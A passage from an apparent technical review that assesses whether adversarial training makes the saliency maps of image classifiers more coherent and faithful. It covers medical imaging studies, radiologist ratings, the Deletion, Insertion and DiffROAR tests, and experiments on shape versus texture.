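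The best budget differed between images. A budget of 4 gave clear maps for three example lesions but a noisy one for a fourth, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best budget. Choosing a budget for each image would be risky, because each budget produces a different network. A doctor who picked the clearest of several maps would be choosing it for its appearance, and it might come from a network that hadn't made the diagnosis.

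Integrated Gradients with the usual black baseline works badly here because it gives dark pixels almost no score, and black is strongly associated with melanoma. Margeloiu and colleagues used two other baselines: uniform random noise, and the image itself with strong Gaussian noise added. With both, the robust models' scores lay mostly inside the lesion. On one melanoma, the map with the uniform-noise baseline also highlighted areas of varying colour, which are common in melanoma.

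Some of this colour pattern could come from the photograph. But the standard model's map didn't show it, so the robust model's gradients must at least be smooth enough for it to appear. With the Gaussian baseline, the difference between image and baseline is pure noise, so it can't reproduce the lesion's colours. The shift onto the lesion occurred with both baselines and with plain gradients, so it is better established than the attention to colour.

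Two coarser methods gave less consistent results. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, here 50 × 50 pixels, and records how far the predicted probability falls. It located the lesion well in several images at a budget of 4.5, but not at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Grad-CAM highlighted only the lesion at a budget of 1.5, but at other budgets it also highlighted ordinary skin. If a network depended on the lesion alone, both methods should show this for the same network. With so many budgets tested, a method may also single out the lesion at one of them by chance.

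Even the gradient maps of robust models sometimes highlighted hairs or dark regions, or remained noisy. In one example, the map from a network trained with a perturbation budget of 1 mostly marked hairs, while the maps from networks trained with larger budgets marked the lesion. A map that marks hairs may still be accurate, since the network may depend on them. If it does, its developers need to know, and Margeloiu and colleagues expect the maps to be used mainly for finding such faults in the near term.

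The maps also changed noticeably between networks that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training images. A map therefore describes one particular network and may not reveal much about the disease, although these changes don't prove that any of the maps is wrong.

Margeloiu and colleagues then tried to recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. They took a robust network trained with a budget of 3, divided it into five groups of layers and froze the early groups. They then retrained the later groups with ordinary training and a very small learning rate. Retraining groups 3 to 5 made the maps less noisy and raised accuracy by 3%, though accuracy stayed below that of the standard model. They conjecture that clear maps depend mainly on robust early layers, whose features the later layers can combine freely. If the gain is in percentage points, it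 is about 22 of the 747 test images in this experiment, so it needs confirmation on a larger set.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers judged visual coherence by eye, and only on correctly classified images. This leaves out wrong diagnoses, the cases in which a doctor most needs a helpful map. With an outline of each lesion, they could have computed what share of a map's total score falls inside the lesion. They considered existing quantitative tests unsuitable for a network trained to resist alterations, because these tests alter the image. This isn't fully convincing, since adversarial training covers only small alterations and the tests can delete whole regions. The researchers also caution that the dataset contains only one skin type and that the maps could make doctors overconfident.

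### Ratings by radiologists

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, had six radiologists judge saliency maps. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, knee magnetic resonance images (MRI) and lung computed tomography (CT) images. Their attacks took ten PGD steps under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For each kind of scan, they compared a standard model, an adversarially trained model, and one trained adversarially with dual batch normalisation, which is meant to preserve accuracy.

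Ordinary batch normalisation rescales the output $z$ of each filter in a layer:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's outputs over the current batch of images, and the network learns γ and β. Attacked images produce different outputs from ordinary ones, so a single layer has to fit a mixture of the two. Suppose a filter's outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. With γ = 1 and β = 0, an output of 4 becomes 2 in a batch of ordinary images and 0.5 in a batch of attacked ones.

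Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets of these layers, each with its own statistics and learned values, while the filters stay the same for both. In each training step, ordinary images pass through the first set and their attacked copies through the second. The step then lowers the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta', \gamma, \gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta', \gamma; x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta', \gamma'; x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

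θ′ stands for the shared weights, and γ and γ′ for the parameters of the two sets. After training, ordinary scans go through the first set.

To explain why this helps, Han and colleagues point out that adversarial training shrinks both the gradient and the second derivatives of the loss, which smooths the loss around each image. They argue that with a single set of layers, the smoothing goes too far and removes details that help distinguish diseases. In that network, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the total, carried nearly the same information, as though the network had become shallower. When the network with two sets processed ordinary images, its layers differed from one another about as much as those of a standard model.

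Han and colleagues don't specify which set they used to compute the maps. The network uses the same filters with either set, but it computes one function with the first, which makes accurate diagnoses, and another with the second, which resists attacks. If they used the second set, the radiologists rated maps of a function that doesn't make the diagnoses.

Han and colleagues picked 100 images at random from each dataset for the ratings. Each radiologist independently scored how well each model's saliency map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no relation) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous relation).

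| | Chest X-ray | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CheXpert | kneeMRI | LUNA16 |
| Images | 191,027 X-rays | 3,081 slices from 917 scans | 6,691 patches from 888 scans |
| Diagnosis | Findings such as pneumonia | Injury to the anterior cruciate ligament | Malignant tumour |
| Mean rating, standard model | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mean rating, adversarial training | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
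| Mean rating, adversarial training with dual batch normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

A Friedman test, which checks whether raters rank the three maps consistently, gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for every kind of scan. These values are too small because they treat all 600 ratings of each model as independent, although the ratings come from only 100 images. With 100 independent rankings of three maps, the smallest possible p-value is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The result also holds for each radiologist separately. The largest of these individual p-values, listed in the preprint by Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), is 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

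Every radiologist gave the highest average rating to the saliency maps from the model with dual batch normalisation, for all three kinds of scan. The order of the other two models varied. One radiologist gave the standard model's knee maps an average of 1.65 and those of the ordinary adversarially trained model 1.05.

Even the best maps, however, averaged below 3, the score for a definite but partial relation. A score of 2 stands for a doubtful relation of moderate degree. All six raters were co-authors, and one, Daniel Truhn, had helped to devise the study, according to the preprint's list of contributions. Hiding which model produced each map would have reduced bias only a little, because the standard models' maps look like noise and are easy to recognise.

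In a smaller comparison, Han and colleagues tested whether random changes to the training images would improve saliency maps as much as adversarial ones. One radiologist rated the maps of 100 chest X-rays, and the average rating was 1.14 after training with weak random noise, 1.35 with stronger noise and 2.14 with adversarial training. The improvement therefore depends at least partly on the direction of the perturbations, as one would expect if adversarial training penalises the gradient.

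A high rating means the bright areas lie where a radiologist sees signs of the disease. Radiologists' ratings are better evidence of visual coherence than the impressions of computer scientists, because they draw on medical knowledge. But a map that marked every abnormal-looking structure would get a high rating regardless of how the network reached its diagnosis, so the ratings don't measure faithfulness.

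The study also didn't measure how much the maps help. The radiologists judged how useful a map would be, which people can get wrong, but they didn't make diagnoses with and without one or use the maps to look for the network's mistakes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that whether such maps make diagnosis more accurate or reliable is still an open question.

### The cost in diagnostic accuracy

Doctors would probably not accept worse diagnoses in exchange for clearer maps. Han and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the small knee and lung datasets, and the loss was less pronounced on the X-rays. With dual batch normalisation, the preprint by Han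 and colleagues gives these values:

| Finding | Standard model | Robust model, dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lung tumour (CT) | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Healthy knee ligament (MRI) | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Partially injured ligament (MRI) | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Completely ruptured ligament (MRI) | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| Fluid in the lungs, or oedema (X-ray) | 0.937 | 0.927 |
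| Consolidation (X-ray) | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Partly collapsed lung, or atelectasis (X-ray) | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Air around the lung, or pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| Fluid around the lung, or effusion (X-ray) | 0.912 | 0.931 |

On CT and MRI, the two models differ by at most 0.003. On X-rays, the difference ranges from a gain of 0.055 for an enlarged heart to a loss of 0.074 for pneumothorax, but the average over the seven findings hardly changes (0.871 and 0.864). None of the differences is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because with only 202 X-rays in the test set, a real loss on a rare finding could easily go undetected.

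Han and colleagues also trained on 1% and 10% of the X-rays (1,910 and 19,103 images). With dual batch normalisation, accuracy on most findings kept rising as they added data, but with ordinary adversarial training, the AUC for an enlarged heart, oedema and pneumothorax remained low even with all 191,027 images. Both kinds of adversarial training did worse than standard training on pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of the X-rays show it.

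A larger test of diagnosis used 22,433 X-rays from ChestX-ray8, a collection from a different institution that was not used in training. Dual batch normalisation again did better than ordinary adversarial training and came close to the standard model, but it was slightly worse on an enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because pixel intensity differs between the two collections and robust training needs more data. The radiologists rated no saliency maps from ChestX-ray8, so their ratings may not carry over to X-rays from another hospital.

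Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, also found that adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly. They used 33,920 chest X-rays of people with COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia or healthy lungs, and trained a standard and a robust version of each of six convolutional networks. On unaltered images, three of the robust versions were more accurate than their standard counterparts and three were less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.7%.

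But these networks may be less robust than they seem. Yang and colleagues used the single-step fast gradient sign method to both train and test them. Such training can leave a network vulnerable to PGD, and a network that gains so little robustness might also lose little accuracy on unaltered images. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) likewise reports a slight drop in accuracy on such images after adversarial training.

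Adversarial training may have reduced accuracy so little partly because the perturbations were small. Han and colleagues' perturbation budget is about a third of the smallest ℓ∞ budget that Tsipras and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. But in the preprint, raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.04 hardly changed accuracy with dual batch normalisation. This makes sense if ordinary scans pass through their own batch normalisation layers, which the attacks affect only through the shared filters.

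### Comparing maps with expert annotations

Yang and colleagues also had infection masks, which mark the affected parts of the lung, for 2,913 of the COVID-19 X-rays. They compared these masks with Grad-CAM maps, mainly from VGG19, a convolutional network they chose because its maps looked most coherent. Standard models often highlighted medical devices, written labels and areas outside the lungs. The standard and robust versions of VGG19 both placed most of their highlights within the infected areas, but the robust version's highlights were more concentrated.

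On X-rays with writing in a corner, the robust VGG19's saliency maps still highlighted the writing, although they also highlighted areas inside the lung. Adversarial training therefore seems to have added attention to relevant areas without removing attention to the irrelevant writing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the robust maps agree considerably more with the radiologists' findings, but they judged this by eye on a few correctly classified images. They could have calculated the overlap using the 583 masks in the test set.

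In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) took six networks trained on ImageNet, five robust and one standard, and retrained only the last layer of each to detect fractures in bone X-rays. Medical specialists marked 69 images with the points they considered critical for the diagnosis. Najafi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of these points that fall among a saliency map's brightest pixels. If the pixel scores were random, the brightest 15% of pixels would cover about 15% of the points.

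| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack of 4/255 | Coverage by brightest 5%, plain gradient | Coverage by brightest 15%, plain gradient | Coverage by brightest 15%, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.21% | 86.96% | 31.65% | 62.72% | 57.36% |
| Swin | 97.63% | 82.21% | 26.02% | 59.08% | 53.34% |
| NIG | 97.63% | 79.45% | 20.85% | 47.99% | 45.74% |
| Revisiting | 99.01% | 78.85% | 33.28% | 60.88% | 52.36% |
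| Light | 98.62% | 69.37% | 17.47% | 40.47% | 24.78% |
| Standard | 93.48% | 0% | 10.39% | 25.84% | 10.59% |

Every robust network's saliency maps covered more of the marked points than the standard network's did, and coverage generally increased with robustness. The standard network's Integrated Gradients maps did worse than random scores. Coverage is a sensible measure because highlighting a larger area can't increase it.

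The comparison can't isolate the effect of robustness, though, because the networks also have different architectures. At least Swin and Light are vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. The standard network was also the least accurate on unaltered images, so its maps may be worse only because it detects fractures less well. Random scores are a weak control, since fractures lie on bones. A map that traced the edges of bones and ignored the dark background would probably do better than random scores without locating any fracture, so a simple edge detector would have been a better control. The paper also describes its annotators inconsistently, as one orthopaedic surgeon in the abstract, a radiologist in the introduction and two orthopaedic surgeons in the results.

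Architecture alone can have a similar effect. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, a much simpler network was more robust than ResNet-50 after ordinary training on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, and its saliency maps were more concentrated on the regions of interest. Because Han and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues each kept the architecture the same, their comparisons are more informative about adversarial training.

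### Brain images with a known answer

In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) built images whose informative pixels they knew in advance, so they didn't need expert annotations. They studied networks that use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps activity across the brain, to identify the mental task a person was performing.

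Each artificial image has 32 × 32 pixels and belongs to class A, B or C. It contains six small active squares and a good deal of random noise. One square is unique to the class, two others each also appear in one other class, and three appear in all classes. The ideal map for class A is the pattern of A minus the average pattern of the three classes:

| Classes in which the square is active | Value in A | Average value | Ideal score for A |
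|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A and one other | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only, or C only | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B and C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

A good map therefore has to give no weight to the three squares that all classes share, even though they are bright, and negative scores to places where activity would indicate another class. McClure and colleagues scored each map by its correlation with the ideal one. They used a second score to test whether the map for class B, computed on an image of class A, showed the changes that would turn the image into one of class B.

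One study compared plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the image, SmoothGrad, training with random noise and ℓ2 adversarial training, using small fully connected networks and several linear models. Every model classified all the test images correctly, but the quality of the saliency maps varied widely. A network's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that its map shows where the information lies.

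When the squares had fixed positions, a simple classifier that compares each image with the average image of each class did best on the first score. Adversarially trained networks generally came next, and a nonlinear one did best on the second score. McClure and colleagues then shifted the squares by up to one pixel from person to person, since active regions also vary in position between real brains. With the shifts, an adversarially trained linear network led slightly on the first score, and an adversarially trained nonlinear network led on the second.

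For the test on real scans, McClure and colleagues used activity maps of 965 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants had performed seven tasks, including language, gambling and working memory tasks. The researchers trained a three-dimensional convolutional network on the maps of 788 participants and tested it on those of another 95. They limited the adversarial perturbations to about 10% of a standard deviation per voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. To save computation, they used each backward pass to update both the network's weights and the perturbation.

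The adversarially trained convolutional network had the best saliency maps on both measures, by a statistically significant margin. Its accuracy was 98.07%, not significantly different from the 98.39% achieved with ordinary training. The simple classifier that had done well on the first artificial images had the lowest score on the first measure, so good results on artificial images don't guarantee the same on real scans.

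For real scans, the correct saliency map is not known exactly. McClure and colleagues approximated it by taking a person's activity map for a task and subtracting that person's average over all seven tasks. This reference contains much of the image given to the network, including its noise, so the comparison could favour saliency maps that copy the input. However, maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image copy the input more directly, and they scored lower than the adversarially trained network's plain gradients. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

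Both scores compare the map with the information in the images, which may differ from the information the network uses. A network could recognise class A just from the square unique to A. A faithful map would then mark only that square, and its correlation with the ideal map would be about 0.58 instead of 1. Adversarial training may have improved the scores by making the gradient a better description of the network, or by making the network use more of the informative regions. Either would help a neuroscientist who wants to find those regions, but only the first would make the map more faithful.

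## Whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction

Researchers usually test a saliency map's faithfulness by removing pixels in order of their scores and recording how the network's output changes. This works reasonably well for comparing several maps of the same network. Comparing a standard model with a robust one is harder, because the two networks can react differently to the removal itself.

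### Deletion and Insertion

The Deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a fixed value, records the probability of the predicted class, and continues down the ranking until no original pixels remain. In the notation of *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the result after $k$ removals is

$$\mathrm{Deletion}^{(k)} = f\big(x_{[x_i = x_0,\; i \in u]}\big)$$

where $u$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and $x_0$ is the replacement value. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good, because it means the probability fell early.

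Suppose an image consists of four patches, A to D. One map ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them in the reverse order. The probability of the predicted class changes as follows:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing A first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Removing D first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so its area is a quarter of the average of its two endpoints. For the first map, the total is ¼ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. For the second map, the total is 0.65, so the first map is more faithful.

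Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. With the first map, restoring patch A gives the same image as removing B, C and D from the original, which has a probability of 0.50. The full curve is 0.10, 0.50, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90. Its area is 0.65, compared with only 0.30 for the second map.

### Unfamiliar images

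A photograph with a tenth of its pixels replaced by grey is unlike any image in the training set. The predicted probability may fall because the network has lost evidence or because it responds erratically to unfamiliar images. The replacement value can also be meaningful. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a matchstick photograph, in which zero-valued pixels represent darkness.

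The choice of replacement can make the test almost useless for distinguishing a saliency map from a random ranking. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with a value far below any in the scans, the Deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random ranking. When they instead used attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the removed patches, the area was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random ranking.

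Using each scan's own minimum intensity as the fixed value worked better, with areas of 0.323 and 0.476. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of saliency methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the two best methods were never more than 0.01 apart, well within the uncertainty. Their network was only 57% accurate, and they tested no robust models. A convolutional network has no equally simple way to skip a patch, because its filters slide over the whole image.

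ROAD, short for "remove and debias", replaces removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, which keeps the altered image closer to a real one. Bhusal and colleagues used it in their 2026 work on adversarial training. But *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that ROAD, Deletion, Insertion and tests with retraining often rank saliency methods differently, so a good score on one test is limited evidence that the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

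Removing pixels creates images unlike those the models were trained on, which could bias a comparison between standard and robust models in either direction. The plain gradient of a standard model marks scattered pixels, so removing them covers the photograph in grey dots. If a standard model is more sensitive to such dots than a robust one, its probability may fall quickly wherever the dots are, making its map seem more faithful than it is. On the other hand, removing whole regions creates sharp new edges, which could affect a robust model more if it relies on outlines. A useful control is to remove random pixels, equally scattered, from each network's input and measure how much faster the probability falls when the pixels marked by the map are removed instead.

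### Twelve networks and nine methods

Nourelahi and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of five convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. They added two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and attacked images. They made maps with nine methods from three families:

- The gradient-based methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average effect over many combinations of the other pixels.
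- The CAM-based methods were Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which weights the final feature maps by the weights of the last layer.
- The perturbation-based methods were LIME, RISE, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation. They hide or blur parts of the image and observe the output.

For each architecture, the main comparison used 2,000 photographs that both the standard and the robust model classified correctly. Each photograph had one object, which people had marked with a box covering at most half of the picture. Besides Deletion and Insertion, the researchers measured how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside this box, and how often a box drawn around the map's bright region matched it. The boxes matched if their overlap was more than half of the area they covered together. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the standard model's value first and the robust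 model's second.

| Method | Brightest pixel in box | Boxes match | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 64.50% → 86.15% | 36.45% → 54.05% | 0.585 → 0.500 | 0.125 → 0.078 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30% → 86.65% | 40.55% → 51.35% | 0.630 → 0.530 | 0.086 → 0.045 |
| SHAP | 74.05% → 87.35% | 36.25% → 52.15% | 0.631 → 0.536 | 0.077 → 0.039 |
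| Grad-CAM | 91.95% → 91.95% | 66.10% → 67.15% | 0.800 → 0.466 | 0.115 → 0.056 |
| CAM | 92.00% → 91.95% | 65.80% → 67.10% | 0.799 → 0.466 | 0.115 → 0.056 |
| RISE | 93.20% → 92.05% | 52.60% → 65.75% | 0.819 → 0.469 | 0.108 → 0.050 |
| LIME | 81.05% → 78.80% | 45.50% → 46.95% | 0.803 → 0.471 | 0.108 → 0.042 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25% → 90.15% | 58.00% → 57.90% | 0.809 → 0.481 | 0.122 → 0.057 |
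| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70% → 63.95% | 33.45% → 30.85% | 0.738 → 0.517 | 0.125 → 0.087 |

Robust training significantly improved the gradient-based maps on the two box measures, but not the other two families. The plain gradient improved in all five architectures, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP did not. In AlexNet, the share of matching boxes for Integrated Gradients fell from 43.90% to 36.70%. The CAM-based maps did not improve, probably because their grid is coarse.

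The box measures test whether a map points to the object, so they measure visual coherence rather than faithfulness. Robust training may be unnecessary even for making maps point to the object. Grad-CAM on the standard ResNet-50 placed its brightest pixel in the box more often than any gradient-based method on the robust ResNet-50, and the standard network was far more accurate on ImageNet (76.15% against 56.25%).

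### Why confidence distorts the scores

In this table, every method scored better on the robust network under Deletion but worse under Insertion, across the architectures. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a difference in the networks' confidence. On photographs that both ResNet-50s classified correctly, the standard one gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one only 0.56.

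In the four-patch example, suppose a second network gives exactly half the first one's probability for every version of the image. The same map ranks the patches equally well for both networks, but the second network's Deletion area is 0.15 instead of 0.30, which looks better, and its Insertion area is about 0.33 instead of 0.65, which looks worse.

Average confidence and average Deletion area had a rank correlation of 0.88 across networks, and the correlation for individual images was 0.78. The AdvProp networks help separate the effect of confidence from that of adversarial training, because they were trained on attacked images but were as confident as the standard ResNet-50. Their Deletion areas for plain gradients were 0.120 and 0.140, close to the standard network's 0.125. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare networks with different confidence.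 *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes the same objection and proposes normalising the areas.

A rough correction is to divide each area by the network's average confidence. For ResNet-50's plain gradient, this gives a Deletion score of 0.14 for both versions, so the robust model's advantage disappears. The Insertion score becomes 0.66 for the standard model and 0.89 for the robust one, which reverses the original result. After correction, the robust version scores higher than the standard one on Insertion in all five architectures with the plain gradient, but lower in four of the five with Grad-CAM.

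This agrees with the box measures and suggests that robust training makes plain gradients somewhat more faithful. But the correction uses averages instead of individual curves, and it doesn't remove the effect of unfamiliar images. Insertion with a plain gradient puts scattered pixels on a blank background, and robust networks may just handle such images better. Grad-CAM restores compact regions, so the lack of a gain with Grad-CAM doesn't rule out this explanation.

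### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining is one way to deal with unfamiliar images. In the ROAR test (remove and retrain), researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The new network has trained on such images, so a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, who introduced the test, found that the plain gradients of standard networks did no better than random rankings.

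Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, argue that a map should also rank important pixels above unimportant ones, which requires a comparison of the two ends of the ranking. Their DiffROAR test, which Gong and colleagues later used, works as follows:

1. Train a standard or robust network and compute the input gradient of the predicted class's logit for every image.
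2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the two networks reach 60% and 45% accuracy, DiffROAR is 15 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative than those with the largest.

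Shah and colleagues averaged results over five runs on each of four datasets. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on two of the datasets and residual networks on the other two. The robust networks were trained against PGD attacks with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Network | Standard model | Robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
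| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | No better than random at most levels | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

The difference between standard and robust models also appeared in three other architectures. At k = 20%, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training, and all three scored about 15 after ℓ∞ training with a budget of 6/255. The difference also held with gradients of the loss, with different training settings, and when random noise instead of zeros replaced the removed pixels on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent, and the fully connected networks had positive scores after either kind of training.

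Larger budgets raised DiffROAR on all four datasets, but Gong and colleagues found the reverse with stronger penalties on ImageNette. So the benefit of robust training is well supported, but it isn't clear that more robustness always means a better ranking.

DiffROAR shares a more basic limitation with ROAR. Retraining measures how much information the remaining pixels contain, but the new network may use that information differently from the one that produced the map. Shah and colleagues assume that networks with the same architecture learn similar features, and they cite evidence for this, but the assumption is least safe when one network is standard and the other robust. Redundant information is also a problem, because if every pixel alone reveals the label, any ranking scores zero, even if the original network uses only one pixel.

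The shape of the gaps may also reveal the label. The brightest pixels in a robust model's saliency map tend to trace the object, so an image that keeps only those pixels shows the object's outline. A new network could recognise this outline without needing the pixel values, so some of the robust models' high scores could reflect how clearly the map outlines the object. Filling the gaps with noise doesn't fully rule this out, because a network might still tell the noise from the photograph.

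### A digit and a distractor

To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues made BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image has a top and a bottom block, each 28 × 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in either block.

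Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When the researchers set the whole square block to zero, almost no prediction changed, which is good evidence that the networks based their predictions on the digit. But the gradient maps of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the ℓ2-trained robust networks highlighted only the digit. The researchers confirmed this difference by counting how many of the brightest pixels lay in the square block, and the results held for other pairs of digits and for all ten.

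Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image marks places that matter in other images. When they tested the idea by always putting the digit in the top block, the maps of standard networks highlighted only the digit. Five other methods also leaked on standard networks but not on robust ones: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the layers.

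They also checked whether the noise in the maps could be left over from the random starting weights, as can happen for always-black pixels in a linear classifier. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them, so the starting weights explain little of the noise in those networks.

A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Each input is ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five, whichever one holds the label. Shah and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can behave similarly. For data of this kind with a little noise, one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin has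 a loss gradient of equal size everywhere the label can appear, and zero elsewhere.

An ℓ∞ attack of 0.35 defeats the sum. If the label is +1, the attack lowers each of the five numbers by 0.35, and the sum falls from 1 to −0.75. No other linear classifier can withstand this attack either. But a nonlinear function can, by ignoring values smaller than the attack:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big[ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35) \Big]$$

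After the attack, the number that carries the label is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, while the other four contribute nothing, so the prediction stays correct. On the original input, the gradient is 1 for the number that carries the label and zero for the other four. The robust networks that Shah and colleagues trained on this task had the same kind of saliency map. Here, adversarial training makes the map more specific to its input because it forces the network to ignore weak signals in the other positions.

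Whether the standard model's map is unfaithful depends on what it is meant to show. On BlockMNIST, a standard network may well respond to faint digit-like strokes in the square block, because digits do appear there in other images. If so, the map correctly shows what the network is sensitive to, but most people would read it as showing which pixels produced the prediction, and that reading is wrong. If maps are judged by sensitivity, as McClure and colleagues judged them for brain images, some leakage would be desirable.

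### Shape and texture

The maps of robust networks follow contours, which suggests that these networks depend on shape. Zhang and Zhu tested this by altering whole images instead of the marked pixels. Besides replacing textures by style transfer, they increased saturation, which in their experiments means pushing every pixel value $v$ towards 0 or 1:

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v - 1)\,|2v - 1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

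At $p = 2$ the image stays the same. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at $p = 8$ and almost 1 at $p = 1024$, where little remains except outlines and flat areas. The opposite test cuts each image into a grid of patches and shuffles them, which preserves local texture but destroys the overall shape.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256. The first row is ordinary accuracy. The other rows give the share of images each network still classified correctly after the change, out of those it had classified correctly before. The undertrained network is the control with low ordinary accuracy.

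| Test images | Standard | Undertrained | Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.32% | 69.04% | 79.11% | 66.41% |
| Stylised | 16.83% | 9.75% | 22.07% | 19.75% |
| Saturated, p = 1024 | 20.03% | 23.08% | 34.80% | 51.91% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.76% | 75.59% | 78.11% | 58.13% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.50% | 33.41% | 35.03% | 20.14% |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 patches | 10.84% | 6.03% | 8.42% | 7.70% |

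The results of the saturation and patch-shuffling tests support the saliency maps well. The more robust network did much better than the standard one when saturation left only outlines, and much worse when the patches were shuffled. The network trained with a smaller perturbation budget fell in between. Every network failed with 8 × 8 patches, so those results provide little evidence about shape. On Tiny ImageNet, the strongly robust network still classified 33.96% of images correctly after full saturation, compared with only 1.93% for the standard network.

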